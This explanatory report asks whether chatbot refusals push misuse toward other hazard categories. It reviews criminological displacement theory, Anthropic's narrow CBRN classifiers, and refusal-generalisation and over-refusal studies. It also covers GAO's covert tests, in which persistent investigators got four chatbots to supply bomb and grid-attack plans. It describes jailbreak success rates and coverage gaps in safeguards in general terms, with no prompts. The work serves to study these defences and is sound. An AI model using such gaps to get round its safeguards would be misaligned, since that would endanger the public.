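# Does refusing one kind of dangerous request push chatbot misuse toward another?

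## What would it mean for a refusal to displace misuse?

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text and can answer questions on almost any subject. Some people ask them for help with serious harm, such as building a weapon or breaking into a computer network, and developers build safeguards so that the chatbot refuses. Developers sort harmful requests into hazard categories and screen some categories more strictly than others. A hazard category is any class of harmful request that a policy, filter or test treats as one unit, such as explosives or cybercrime. Much of the strictest screening concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

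Displacement here means a rise in one kind of misuse caused by a safeguard against another kind. If a chatbot screens some hazards more strictly than others, someone it refuses to help with explosives might give up, or might ask it about incendiary devices and get an answer. If the refusal caused the second request, the safeguard has displaced misuse. Criminologists have debated since the 1970s whether locks, cameras and police patrols displace crime in the same way, and most of the vocabulary comes from them. The evidence for chatbots is thinner. No published study appears to have measured how often refused users move from one hazard to another, so claims about displacement are inferred from related findings.

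How much such a move matters depends on uplift, the increase in a person's chance of causing harm when they use a model rather than only other sources. A chatbot that repeats an encyclopedia entry gives almost no uplift.

### How a chatbot comes to refuse

Refusal training teaches the model itself to decline harmful requests. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI does it. Each training prompt on a sensitive subject belongs to a safety category, such as illicit wrongdoing or privacy, and each category has a written specification of which answers are safe. A reasoning model answers the prompts with the specification included, and another model filters out the unsafe answers. The model in training then learns from the remaining answers, paired with the prompts alone, so that it applies the rules without being shown them. Next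 comes reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers and a scoring system rewards the better ones. OpenAI's older method rewarded a model for refusing correctly. For GPT-5, the company changed the reward to a safety score multiplied by a helpfulness score, each between 0 and 1. A plainly dangerous answer scores zero however useful it is, while a cautious partial answer can still score well.

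The change matters most for dual-use requests, whose answers can serve both legitimate and harmful purposes. Yuan and colleagues show o3, an older OpenAI model, giving opposite responses to two pyrotechnics prompts that sought the same information, because its training focused on the intent a prompt implied. A model trained with the newer method is meant to give general guidance without the operational detail. Refusals today are therefore often partial, so the term "refusal" has to cover any response that withholds the harmful help, even if it offers other help.

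A classifier is a separate model that screens requests or answers for particular hazard categories and can block those it flags. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a paper from the developer Anthropic, describes two, one that checks what the user sends and one that checks the answer as the chatbot writes it. The researchers defined harmful and permissible categories of content in a written document, generated artificial examples from it and trained both classifiers on them. A successor paper, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), adds a classifier that reads each answer in the context of its conversation, and a cascade in which a check that needs more computation runs only on content that a lighter check has flagged. It also quotes OpenAI's description of a fast first-tier filter that determines only whether content relates to biology. A safeguard's coverage is the set of hazard categories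 its builders designed it to detect or refuse, and the coverage of such a filter is narrow. It does not flag a question about incendiaries, which leaves only the model's own refusal training to stop an answer. Either kind of safeguard may also fail against a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to give help its safeguards are meant to withhold.

Developers could in principle draw every boundary wide, but this would lead to over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. Yuan and colleagues describe the older dilemma, in which policy writers could either forbid virology questions altogether or permit them and risk a dangerous answer. In *Useless but Safe?*, Zheng, Morgan and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models 398 queries that look harmful but have an innocent purpose. On the first reply, the models supplied between 10.5 and 37.6 percent of the information the innocent user needed. When the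 same query included its purpose, the range rose to between 25.1 and 72.1 percent, so the models had known much of what they withheld. Classifiers also use computing power for every check, and every false alarm blocks a legitimate user; *Constitutional Classifiers++* treats limits on both as conditions of deployment. A developer that will accept only so much over-refusal and computation has to choose where to accept them, and so draws a boundary around some hazards and not others.

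### What a refused person can do

The simplest response to a refusal is desistance, in which the user gives up the harmful aim. Another is persistence, in which the user keeps seeking the same help by rewording the request, arguing or attempting a jailbreak. The user may instead ask for help with a different hazard, which is category switching if the refusal prompted it. The user may also take the original request to another model, or leave chatbots altogether for a search engine, a manual or an acquaintance.

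Developers find it hard to tell whether a refusal has stopped misuse or displaced it. *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (2026), a study of emotionally and ethically sensitive conversations, found that refusals repeated word for word lead to a dead end in which the user either escalates or stops interacting. The developer can see escalation, but a user who stops interacting may have given up or may have switched to a rival chatbot, and the developer's records look the same in both cases.

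A follow-up question is not a sign of bad intent either. Zheng and colleagues built their test around seven things a person might do after an unhelpful reply, including explaining the purpose, rephrasing, pushing back and pivoting to a related subtopic. In their running example, a user taking a marketing course asks for help impersonating a celebrity on social media. The model refuses, and the user then asks what makes that celebrity's online voice distinctive. All the users in the test were simulated and innocent by design, so the study cannot show how people with harmful aims behave. It does show that moving to a related topic is an ordinary way to repair a conversation, and anyone looking for category switching in chat records would have to allow for that.

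In the same study, conversations ended at similar levels of harmfulness however cautious the model had been at the start. Zheng and colleagues conclude that an opening refusal gives no lasting safety advantage. This conclusion calls for some caution because they scored each conversation by its worst reply, so extra turns could raise the score but not lower it.

### Displacement as a causal claim

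Criminologists use "displacement" to mean something more specific than crime turning up elsewhere. *Defining Displacement*, a guide for police from the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, limits the term to changes offenders make to keep offending when opportunities shrink. In *Displacement*, a 1994 review of 55 studies, Hesseling warns that researchers who see crime rise near a prevention project usually assume the project caused it, when the number of offenders, the available opportunities or the general trend may have changed independently.

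Carried over to chatbots, a claim of displacement has four parts:

1. The chatbot refused a request in category A.
2. The same person later made a request in category B.
3. The answer to that later request helped.
4. The person would not have made the later request without the refusal.

Take a user who asks about explosives and then about incendiaries. Any of the four can be missing.

If the chatbot answers the explosives question and the user goes on to incendiaries anyway, the user is widening a plan, and no safeguard has pushed them. *The Crime Displacement Hypothesis*, Gabor's 1981 study of a burglary-prevention scheme near Ottawa, makes the equivalent point that a measure has to work before it can displace crime. If the refusal holds and the user never asks about incendiaries, they have either given up (desistance) or kept rewording the explosives question (persistence). If the user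 does ask about incendiaries but the chatbot refuses again, or gives only generalities found in any reference book, the user has tried to switch, but misuse has not risen. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Step 49* describes a similar failure among bank and post-office robbers, who took sledgehammers to new counter screens with little success.

The last condition is the hardest to establish. A user may have planned from the start to ask about both weapons, and would then have asked about incendiaries however the chatbot responded to the first question. Or the user may be a novelist or a student of fire safety working through a list. A chat record shows the order of the two questions, but not whether the user would have asked the second if the chatbot had answered the first.

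Gabor's study shows how a comparison between groups can mislead. Households in the scheme engraved their valuables and put warning decals on their doors. In the eighteen months after the scheme began, the participating homes had no burglaries and the others had 34. The participants had also suffered fewer burglaries before the scheme, so at least part of this difference can't be attributed to burglars moving next door. People who ask chatbots about explosives presumably also differ from other users to begin with. They would probably ask about incendiaries more often than the average user even if no chatbot had ever refused them, and anyone who simply compared the two groups would mistake that habit for displacement.

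Gabor also describes what he calls spurious displacement, in which the authorities change their behaviour but offenders do not. When one offence declines, police may enforce the law on another more strictly, which raises the recorded figures for that offence. Similarly, if a developer tightened its rules on explosives and improved its detection of requests about incendiaries in the same month, its statistics could show a rise in incendiary requests even if users had not changed what they asked for.

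### A gap is not yet displacement

A coverage gap is a hazard that a safeguard leaves out. It exists whether or not anyone turns to it after a refusal, and a tester can find one in an afternoon by sending prompts in each category and noting which ones the chatbot answers. Finding displacement requires evidence about who made a request, what came before it, and why they made it.

Car theft shows the difference between a gap and displacement. When Britain required steering-column locks on new cars at the start of the 1970s, older cars still lacked them, which left a gap. Displacement occurred when thieves turned to those older cars. *Step 49* describes this as one of the few well-documented cases in which displacement wiped out most of a measure's gains in the short run. A university library had a gap without displacement. Clarke and Weisburd report in *Diffusion of Crime Control Benefits*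 that the library's electronic security system could not detect stolen audiovisual cassettes, yet thefts of cassettes fell as sharply as thefts of books. Borrowers seem not to have known about the gap.

A safeguard can also reduce misuse that it does not target. Clarke and Weisburd call this diffusion of benefits, the opposite of displacement. They attribute it to deterrence, in which offenders overestimate how far the risk of being caught extends, and discouragement, in which offenders feel that the reward no longer justifies the effort, even where the risk has not changed. Both could affect chatbot users. Someone who is firmly refused help with explosives may suppose that the company is watching everything they type, or may decide that the chatbot is useless for such purposes and stop asking. Nobody has shown that this happens, but it is no more speculative than the assumption that refused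 users move on to another hazard.

A gap also does harm without any displacement, because the chatbot still helps a person who wanted incendiaries from the outset and never asked about anything else. The case for closing a gap therefore doesn't require proof that refused users are moving to it, though the stronger claim that the safeguard in category A made category B worse does.

### Which kinds of displacement are category switching

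The standard classification goes back to Thomas Reppetto, who distinguished five forms of displacement in 1976. Andresen (2010) explains each in *Displacement*, and Hamilton-Smith's definitions in *Anticipated Consequences* depend on whether the intended offence stays the same. The chatbot counterparts in the table are analogies.

| Form | In crime | With a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Place | The same offence in a different location | The user takes the request to another model or source |
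| Time | The same offence at a different time | The user waits and asks again |
| Target | The same offence against a different type of target | The user seeks the same help for use against a different victim |
| Tactic | The same intended offence by a different method | The user keeps the aim and asks about another means |
| Offence | A different type of offence | The user drops the original aim and asks for help with another crime |

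Category switching can fall under either of the last two rows. If a man who wants to destroy a building turns from explosives to incendiaries, he has changed his method but not his intended offence, so a criminologist would call it a change of tactics. If he turned to credit-card fraud, it would be a change of offence. A developer's policy may record both as a move from one hazard category to another, because the policy classifies requests by subject, while the criminologist's scheme classifies them by aim.

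Hesseling points out that the forms can also combine. A refused user might wait a week, try a different company's model and ask about a different weapon, changing time, place and tactic at once. Each company would have a record of only one of the two requests.

According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement*, strongly motivated offenders displace more readily than opportunists, and people tend to move towards crimes that resemble what they already know and offer a similar reward. On that reasoning, a switch from explosives to incendiaries is more plausible than one from explosives to a biological weapon. The analogy may understate the risk in one respect, because the effort of learning a new crime puts many burglars off, whereas a chatbot that answers supplies some of the knowledge.

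Even so, the theory doesn't imply that offenders will always switch. Andresen says the belief that crime always moves assumes that offenders need to commit a certain amount of it, are flexible, act rationally, and have alternatives available. But he argues that offenders rational enough to change crimes in response to risk and reward can also be made to stop, if the risks rise or the rewards fall far enough. The evidence, as far as it goes, supports his argument, since evaluations of crime prevention have found displacement in only about a quarter of tests for it.

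### Benign and malign displacement

Displacement can leave the world better or worse off than it would have been without the safeguard. Criminologists call it benign when the new crime does less harm than the one it replaces, and malign when it does more. Andresen's example of malign displacement is a car thief who takes up armed robbery. Hamilton-Smith describes a burglary-prevention project in the English town of Burnley during which criminal damage rose. He suggests that burglars who had failed to get through newly secured doors caused some of the damage, which would make the increase partly a sign of the project's success.

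A refusal that turned someone from a biological weapon to an incendiary device looks benign by the same standard, since the worst outcome of a biological weapon is so much larger, but the judgement also depends on each weapon's chance of success. A person with no laboratory training might never have produced a working biological weapon, with or without a chatbot, but might well manage to start a fire. For that person, the switch would replace a remote chance of catastrophe with a likely crime, and whether it was benign would depend on how remote that chance had been.

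## Which hazards do developers screen, and which are left to general refusals?

Developers' usage policies forbid using a model for help with practically any weapon. Their strictest safeguards cover much less, mainly chemical and biological weapons and, more recently, some kinds of hacking. Developers also forbid help with explosives and incendiary devices, but as far as published documents show, they leave most of the enforcement to refusal training and account monitoring.

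### Anthropic's ASL-3 measures

Anthropic has described one of these boundaries in detail. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first issued in 2023, requires stronger safeguards once a model reaches a set level of dangerous capability, or once the company can no longer be sure that the model falls well short of it. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter standard than it had applied to any earlier model. The threshold for this standard is the ability to significantly help people with a basic scientific education obtain, make or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 had reached this threshold, and adopted the standard as a precaution.

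Anthropic already trained its models to refuse dangerous CBRN requests before it added Constitutional Classifiers under ASL-3 to block "a narrow class of harmful CBRN information". The company says the ASL-3 deployment measures do not aim to address issues unrelated to CBRN, or to withhold single facts that anyone can look up, such as the chemical formula of a well-known nerve agent. The measures therefore did not cover questions about conventional explosives, and if Opus 4 declined to answer one, the likely reason was its refusal training.

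Other parts of the programme had the same scope. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a bounty of $1,500 to $26,000 for outsiders who report a universal CBRN jailbreak, meaning one that works on most questions in that domain. A method that worked only for explosives would not qualify. The company also hired firms to watch public forums and black markets for universal CBRN jailbreaks.

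Coverage is selective even within CBRN. Anthropic assumes that an attacker without expert training would need dozens of answers over weeks or months. It built the classifiers around particular routes to a weapon and keeps the details of those routes internal. It acknowledges that the classifiers offer less protection against attackers who need only a little guidance or who take a different route, but it considers both less likely.

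Anthropic's tests followed the same priorities. Before release, the company checked whether the classifiers would block several sets of biology questions, or the model's answers to them. The classifiers blocked everything from an internal trial about planning an attack, 72.3 percent of a virology test and 64.6 percent of a public benchmark of hazardous knowledge. Anthropic had not expected them to block everything in the last two, because the compilers had left out the most dangerous material. The company also used known jailbreak techniques to disguise 25 harmful biology questions, producing about 10,000 variations, and the classifiers blocked 99.7 percent of these.

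Anthropic had tested an earlier version of the classifiers in a public challenge on chemical weapons. Of the 339 people who got past it on the first of eight questions, four got past it on all eight, and Anthropic estimates that each of them needed at least 33 hours. The company gives no comparable figures for explosives or any other hazard outside CBRN, so its results can't show how much weaker the protection against those hazards is without a classifier.

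### Why Anthropic kept the boundary narrow

Anthropic aims its scaling policy at the weapons it considers most dangerous and counts only the harm a model adds. In its safeguards report, it measures that harm against a world in which attackers have the tools that were available in 2023. This baseline helps explain why the report does not discuss explosives, since manuals and websites may already supply much of what an attacker needs.

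Classifiers can also raise false alarms by blocking harmless requests. When Anthropic retrained a classifier on variations of known jailbreaks, the success rate of later attacks fell from 11 percent to 0.53 percent. But on test sets such as one of graduate-level biology questions, the false alarm rate rose from 17.9 to 21.5 percent. The company thought it could probably correct this by adding more harmless biology to the training data. It also offers access without the classifiers to customers who have a legitimate need for blocked material, after vetting them manually. A classifier for explosives would presumably raise false alarms too and lead people such as quarry engineers and film pyrotechnicians to ask for exemptions.

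Anthropic also argues that few people have a reason to break its classifiers because they block only a small number of uses. Wider coverage, it says, would frustrate many more users, some of whom would look for jailbreaks and publish them, which might weaken the protection against biological weapons. This is plausible, but the company gives no data on how the number of would-be jailbreakers grows with the number of blocked subjects.

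The company considered a stricter reading of its policy that would require it to guard against every path to harm, however unlikely. It rejected that reading because it judged that the burden would be out of proportion to the benefits and could take effort away from other work on risk.

Anthropic lists seven things it will monitor to check that its case for the safeguards still holds, including new jailbreaks, leaked credentials and changes in its understanding of the threat. The list does not include a rise in requests about other hazards. Anthropic may well notice such a rise while enforcing its usage policy, but in the report it does not count displacement among the classifiers' possible drawbacks.

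### How the scope had changed by late 2026

Anthropic (2026) rewrote its scaling policy in February 2026 and revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons in May. Its system cards also focus on these weapons. Its scaling-policy evaluations of Claude Opus 4.8 covered chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research and the risk that the model would pursue harmful aims of its own. The Claude Opus 5 system card groups the weapons evaluations under chemical and biological risk. Anthropic later released Claude Sonnet 5.5 with the same chemical and biological protections as Opus 5.

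These headings don't include radiological and nuclear weapons, the R and N of CBRN. The headings cover only what Anthropic evaluates, so the classifiers may still screen for both. Conventional explosives appear in neither the 2025 scope nor these later headings.

Screening has meanwhile expanded into cybersecurity. In 2025 Anthropic added a section on hacking to its rules for customers. Its *usage policy update* attributes the change to new risks from models that can act more independently. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* now mentions real-time safeguards "in select domains" and names two programmes, one for cybersecurity and one for life sciences, through which professionals can apply for adjusted safeguards.

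The line between allowed and blocked cyber requests has become quite fine. According to *Claude Opus 5*, by the commentator thezvi, Opus 5 will look for security flaws in source code because finding bugs there is an ordinary part of programmers' work. Its safety filters block the same search in compiled programs, where it is more useful to attackers, even though some people have innocent reasons to look. Anthropic expects the new classifiers to intervene 85 percent less often. A developer can evidently start screening a new hazard and later adjust what it blocks to let more legitimate work through.

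Neither of the two programmes is for people who work with explosives. Blasting and demolition firms would probably need one if Anthropic's classifiers routinely blocked questions about their work, so the lack of one is some evidence that the classifiers do not. The evidence is weak because the policy presents the two programmes as examples, and others may exist.

OpenAI's strictest screening also seems to have begun with biology, the only subject its first-tier filter detects. The news site CyberScoop reported that the company worked with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, between May and August 2025 to test safeguards against biological misuse. But the article describes the work loosely and includes bomb-making instructions among its examples of what the safeguards should prevent, so it is unclear whether the testers tried any questions about explosives.

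### What the usage policies forbid

Anthropic's usage policy, in the version effective 12 November 2026, covers much more than the company's classifiers do. It forbids customers to develop or produce weapons, explosives and "dangerous materials". Another clause lists "explosive or improvised explosive devices" with biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons.

ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Usage Policy*, an entry in an archive of company terms, preserves an earlier wording. That version had the same general ban on explosives, but its clause on CBRN weapons mentioned only "high-yield explosives", which left smaller homemade devices to the general ban. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) presents most of its changes as clarifications and adds that the company drew on new patterns of misuse in weapons development. Dropping "high-yield" probably changed little about what customers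 may do, since the old policy already banned all explosives.

It could still look like displacement in the statistics. If Anthropic counts violations by clause, requests for help with a small homemade bomb would have been counted in a different category from 12 November, although users were asking for the same thing as before.

Neither version of the policy names incendiary devices in its weapons clauses. The current version still covers them, because it forbids systems designed to deliver "lethal or destructive force" and any act of violence against property. But an engineer who built a classifier or a test from the weapons the policy names would include explosives and might leave out incendiaries.

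OpenAI and Google rely on more general principles, at least in the passages that appear in FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test*. Neither company's passage mentions a specific weapon. Google prohibits outputs that "encourage or enable dangerous activities that would cause real-world harm". Under OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, a model should refuse when the context indicates illicit intent, even if the same information would be acceptable elsewhere. A model could then answer a fire safety student's question about incendiaries but refuse the same question from a user who had mentioned a target.

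| Rule or safeguard | Explosives | Limited to "high-yield"? | Incendiary devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's ASL-3 classifiers, May 2025 | Outside the stated scope | Does not arise | Outside the stated scope |
| Anthropic's earlier usage policy | Banned in general, and partly listed with CBRN weapons | Only in the CBRN clause | Not named in the weapons clauses |
| Anthropic's usage policy from November 2026 | Banned in general, and listed with CBRN weapons | No | Not named, but general wording applies |
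| OpenAI's Model Spec, passage in FedScoop | Depends on apparent intent | No | Depends on apparent intent |
| Google's policy, passage in FedScoop | Falls under "dangerous activities" | No | Falls under "dangerous activities" |

### GAO's covert tests

A policy binds the customer but doesn't affect the chatbot until the developer enforces it. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which conducts audits for the US Congress, tested that enforcement for two hazards outside CBRN and reported the results in *Artificial Intelligence*, released in November 2026. In spring 2026, its investigators prompted ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok without telling the developers. According to MeriTalk, a government technology news outlet, they randomly assigned two of the platforms to a scenario about a mass-casualty bomb and the other two to one about economic damage from an attack on the electrical grid.

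All four platforms eventually supplied information an attacker could use, each in less than 12 hours. The two in the bomb scenario gave information on building and detonating an improvised explosive device. Of the two in the grid scenario, one produced a plan for a drone attack and the other a plan for an attack with firearms. GAO has withheld the prompts and does not disclose which platform produced which plan.

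A safeguard can work on most prompts and still fail against someone who keeps asking. Scripps News reports that both platforms in the bomb scenario refused at first. In the grid scenario, one platform refused to explain how to acquire materials but later did so, and both removed some information after supplying it. GAO's investigators got past these safeguards with techniques they describe as common. One company's representatives went through more than 300 of the prompts with GAO and classed about a third of the responses as harmless answers, a third as refusals and a third as redirections towards something safer. Kevin Walsh of GAO replied that the investigators had still got what they were after.

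GAO checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts, and judged them largely viable, though an attack's success would also depend on circumstances beyond the information the platforms supplied. GAO saw the danger in how quickly the platforms assembled existing information, which took hours instead of weeks or months.

That claim about speed is the weakest part of the evidence. Anthropic objected that GAO could not measure uplift because it had no baseline without a chatbot. The investigators had also drawn on outside sources and their own experience to assemble the plans. OpenAI asked GAO to clarify where the details in the plans had come from. GAO referred the company to its description of the method and maintained that ChatGPT had ultimately provided information usable in an attack.

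All four companies told GAO that their products had improved since the tests. OpenAI found three responses that fell short of its policies and said that a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, refused the prompts that had produced them. Anthropic asked for enough detail to reproduce the results and said that it layers its protections because it assumes any one of them can fail. Google described the checks it runs before release. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, said that it moderates different users differently and that GAO's paid American accounts were lower-risk than free or foreign ones. On that account, how strictly a chatbot screens a request can depend on who is asking as well as on the hazard.

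GAO agreed with Anthropic that the tests reflected a single point in time, involved too few trials for statistical significance and did not support comparisons between platforms. For the same reasons, the tests cannot show whether it was easier to get help with explosives than with attacks on the grid.

GAO's tests show that determined testers could get help with hazards that developers had forbidden on four of the most widely used chatbots. GAO ran no biological scenario, so the tests can't show whether those hazards were less well guarded than biological weapons. The fastest successful entrant in Anthropic's chemical-weapons challenge needed 33 hours, compared with GAO's 12, but the tasks differed. The challenge used an early classifier and required detailed answers to eight set questions, while GAO's investigators needed one workable plan and could fill it out from other sources. The difference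 in times is consistent with the idea that classifiers make it harder to get help with a hazard, but it doesn't measure their effect.

The tests were quick, which does set these plans apart from the attacks that Anthropic designed ASL-3 to prevent, in which a novice needs guidance for weeks or months. Over that time, a developer has many chances to interrupt the project by blocking answers, fixing jailbreaks or suspending accounts. It has far fewer if someone can get what they need in a day.

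GAO could not have observed displacement with this test. Its investigators had their scenario before they started and persisted with it whenever a platform refused, so they were not free to switch to another hazard or give up. Some real users presumably do give up after a refusal or a suspended account, but this kind of test cannot measure how many.

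## Does training a model to refuse one category make it refuse others?

Training a small open model (one whose parameters anyone can download) to refuse one kind of harmful request usually makes it refuse other kinds more often too. The size of this effect varies widely. In the most extreme case, the model also began to refuse most harmless requests that sounded dangerous.

Whether refusal spreads to other categories matters for displacement because developers can't train a model on every hazard. *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (2026) points out that they have to choose which risks and phrasings to include. If refusal spreads, a user who switches from explosives to incendiaries may be refused again, even if the developer never trained the model on incendiaries.

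### Testing on a category the model has not seen

Researchers test whether refusal spreads by training a model to refuse requests in one category, then asking it for help in another category that they left out of the training. They compare its answers with those the same model gave before this training, because most models already refuse some requests in every category.

Overlap between categories can make it hard to tell whether refusal training in one has spread to another. A request for malware that steals personal data concerns both malware and privacy, so a model trained to refuse it has also been trained, to some extent, to refuse privacy violations. Researchers also need to test harmless requests, because a model that refused everything would otherwise look perfectly safe.

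We can learn little from some older tests about whether a model will refuse requests involving hazards missing from its training. *From Theft to Bomb-Making* (2024) describes training on 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard collection, and testing on 100 others from it. Good results on this test show that a model has not just memorised its training examples, but the two sets of requests may well cover the same hazards.

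*Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024) comes closer to answering this. Its method interrupts a model's internal processing when the model starts to produce something harmful. The researchers divided their training data into six categories, trained a separate model on each and tested every model on all six. Training on broad categories, such as illegal activities, gave more protection in the other categories than training on narrow ones, such as cybercrime. Explosives would presumably count as a narrow category.

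### Training on political requests alone

López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026), in *Safety for Whom?*, set out to build a model that would refuse to produce political manipulation but still answer ordinary questions about politics. They used Qwen3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, and about 40,000 harmful political prompts. To get refusals to train on, they told Qwen3-8B to refuse each prompt and kept the responses that a second model classified as refusals. If the first attempt failed, they tried again with firmer instructions.

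After four training passes through this data, the model refused 84.75 percent of harmful political requests, up from 9.47 percent. Although the data covered only politics, the model's average rate of unsafe answers on three general collections of harmful requests also fell, from 26.26 percent to 0.14 percent.

Over-refusal rose almost as steeply. The researchers measured it with XSTest, which includes 250 safe prompts that resemble harmful ones in wording or subject. The model refused 2 percent of these before training and 74 percent afterwards. López-Ávila and colleagues conclude that they can't separate the gain in safety from the rise in over-refusal. The near-zero unsafe rate could mean that the model became better at recognising harm, or that it learned to refuse anything that sounds alarming.

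In other runs, the researchers added 5,000 harmless requests to the training data. The table compares one of these runs with the refusal-only run and gives results for a second model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B.

| Model | Training data | Harmful political requests refused | Unsafe answers on general collections | Safe XSTest prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | None | 9.5% | 26.3% | 2.0% |
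| Qwen3-8B | Political refusals only | 84.8% | 0.1% | 74.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | Political refusals and harmless requests | 79.5% | 18.5% | 13.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | None | 4.3% | 58.3% | 0.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Political refusals and harmless requests | 79.2% | 45.5% | 18.0% |

When the training data also included harmless requests, Qwen3-8B still refused most political manipulation and far fewer safe prompts, but most of the spread to other categories disappeared. The harmless requests may not explain all of the change, because this run also made twelve passes over the data instead of four and filled the gaps in the refusal data by a different method. Some spread remained, with the unsafe rate falling from 26.3 to 18.5 percent. That fall is much larger than the differences of at most 2.3 percentage points that the researchers found when they repeated three of their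 recipes with a different random seed.

The researchers also tried to reduce over-refusal within politics. They wrote pairs of prompts on the same subject, one harmless and one harmful. In one pair, the harmless prompt asks what role the Australian Border Force played in a refugee policy, and the harmful one asks for a text condemning the force as malicious. When they added about 5,000 such harmless prompts to the mixed data, Qwen3-8B's refusals of the harmless prompts in unseen pairs fell from 53.0 to 4.6 percent. Its refusals of the harmful prompts fell only from 90.6 to 87.8 percent, and its unsafe rate on the general collections hardly changed. A developer can apparently teach a model to better separate harmless from harmful prompts within a trained subject without losing whatever effect the training has on refusals in other subjects.

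These results come from one topic and mostly one model. Some of the political prompts asked for incitement or radicalisation, which may overlap with the hate and violence prompts in the general collections. The unsafe rate is an average over many hazards, so it does not show how much of the improvement was on weapons prompts.

### Leaving weapons out of the training

In *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) started with Mistral-7B, an open model from 2023, and trained it to be helpful but gave it no safety training. They then trained copies of it on 1,000 further examples, half of them ordinary help and half responses to requests for harassment. They removed any harassment example that also concerned weapons. They trained other copies on requests about illegal acts, with anything about misinformation removed.

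Both kinds of narrow training made the models significantly safer than the helpful-only model, on HarmBench as a whole and on the categories the researchers had removed. HarmBench includes requests for help with biological and chemical weapons, so this result is directly relevant to the hazards that developers screen most strictly. However, the helpful-only model had no safety training, so a model can be significantly safer than it and still answer many dangerous requests.

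The wording of the rules affected how well the effects of training spread to other categories. Del Pinal and colleagues had a larger model rewrite harmful answers according to one of four written constitutions. Three drew on traditions in ethics, and the fourth described an assistant subordinate to humans. The constitution that worked best when training covered every category did not reliably produce the best spread when training covered only one. A developer therefore can't use a model's score on the hazards it was trained on to judge how well the training carries over to others.

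Del Pinal and colleagues explain the spread with the persona selection model. On this view, a language model learns to imitate many characters from its training text, and later training selects one of them. A character who refuses to write harassment would probably also refuse to help with weapons, so a few hundred examples can change the model's behaviour on subjects they don't cover.

If training selects a whole character, as the persona account holds, then training other good behaviour should also increase refusal. *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* reports a test close to this, in which researchers made three Qwen3.5 models less sycophantic (less inclined to tell users what they want to hear). This didn't consistently make the models refuse more harmful requests, and altering them in random directions sometimes worked as well or better. Either sycophancy and refusal belong to different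 parts of the character, or the persona account explains less than it seems to.

Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *C-ΔΘ*, found that refusal spread widely to other categories with much less over-refusal. They changed only the parameters that most influence whether a model refuses a given category, usually less than 5 percent of the total. After they edited Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse more requests about crime, it refused 95.2 percent of the prompts in SORRY-Bench, a broad collection of harmful requests, up from 75.0 percent. On HarmBench the rate rose from 84.5 to 100 percent. Refusals of harmless prompts rose only from 1.2 to 2.6 percent.

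The two studies used different sets of harmless prompts, so this figure isn't directly comparable with the 74 percent in the political study, though it looks much better. XSTest consists of harmless prompts that are easily mistaken for harmful ones. Kasliwal and colleagues also chose the strength of each edit partly to keep refusals of harmless prompts under a limit. Llama had already had extensive safety training, so the edit may have strengthened existing refusals rather than created new ones. "Crime" is also a broad category that overlaps a good deal with both collections.

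Refusal can also stay narrow. In *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), researchers trained models on 256 harmful requests. Every training response explained what was wrong with the request, but only responses to requests containing one chosen word, such as "steal" or "shoot", also explicitly refused. The models became less willing to answer harmless questions containing that word, while their answers to other questions stayed largely the same.

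The results probably differ because of what the refused examples had in common. In the political and harassment experiments, the refused requests were all harmful, so a model could learn to refuse harmful requests in general. In the keyword experiment, every request was harmful, and only the keyword predicted whether the response would contain a refusal statement. A developer whose training examples all mention the same few substances could accidentally train a model to refuse only requests that mention them.

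### What harmful categories share inside a model

A model turns each prompt into long lists of numbers, which researchers can treat as positions in a space with thousands of dimensions. They can find a direction associated with refusal by averaging the positions for requests that the model should refuse and subtracting the average for harmless requests. Adding some of that direction to the model's internal state while it processes a prompt can make it refuse more.

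Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, calculated such directions for eleven kinds of request, including hate speech, assistance with crime and questions too vague to answer. The cosine similarity between directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, was typically between 0.4 and 0.6. Yet adding any of the eleven made the model refuse more requests of every kind, and refusals of harmless prompts rose along with them. The choice of direction mainly changed how the model refused, for example whether it cited a policy or asked for more information.

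Joad and colleagues then used a tool that breaks a model's internal state into simpler features, and found a core of features common to many kinds of refusal, along with others tied to particular subjects or styles. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) gives some support to both findings. When the model already refused a question, adding a direction for harmful content changed the wording of the refusal. But removing features associated with one category selectively reduced refusals in that category, so category-specific features can evidently affect the decision to refuse as well as the wording.

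In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and two versions of Qwen2.5, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, write harmful answers. They weakened each model's refusals and collected the harmful answers it then gave. For every parameter, they estimated whether setting it to zero would make those answers less likely. They then set the parameters that contributed most to zero, except any that mattered for ordinary tasks. This removed between 0.0005 and 0.001 percent of the parameters, or roughly 40,000 to 80,000 in the Llama model.

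Orgad and colleagues tested for spread between categories of harm by identifying parameters from one category and measuring harmful answers in another. The categories were malware, hate speech, physical harm, privacy violations and adult content. For each pair, they removed overlapping prompts with an automatic check and then by hand. A scoring program rated each answer from 0 to 1 based on whether the model complied and how specific and useful the answer was, so vague answers scored low even when the model complied.

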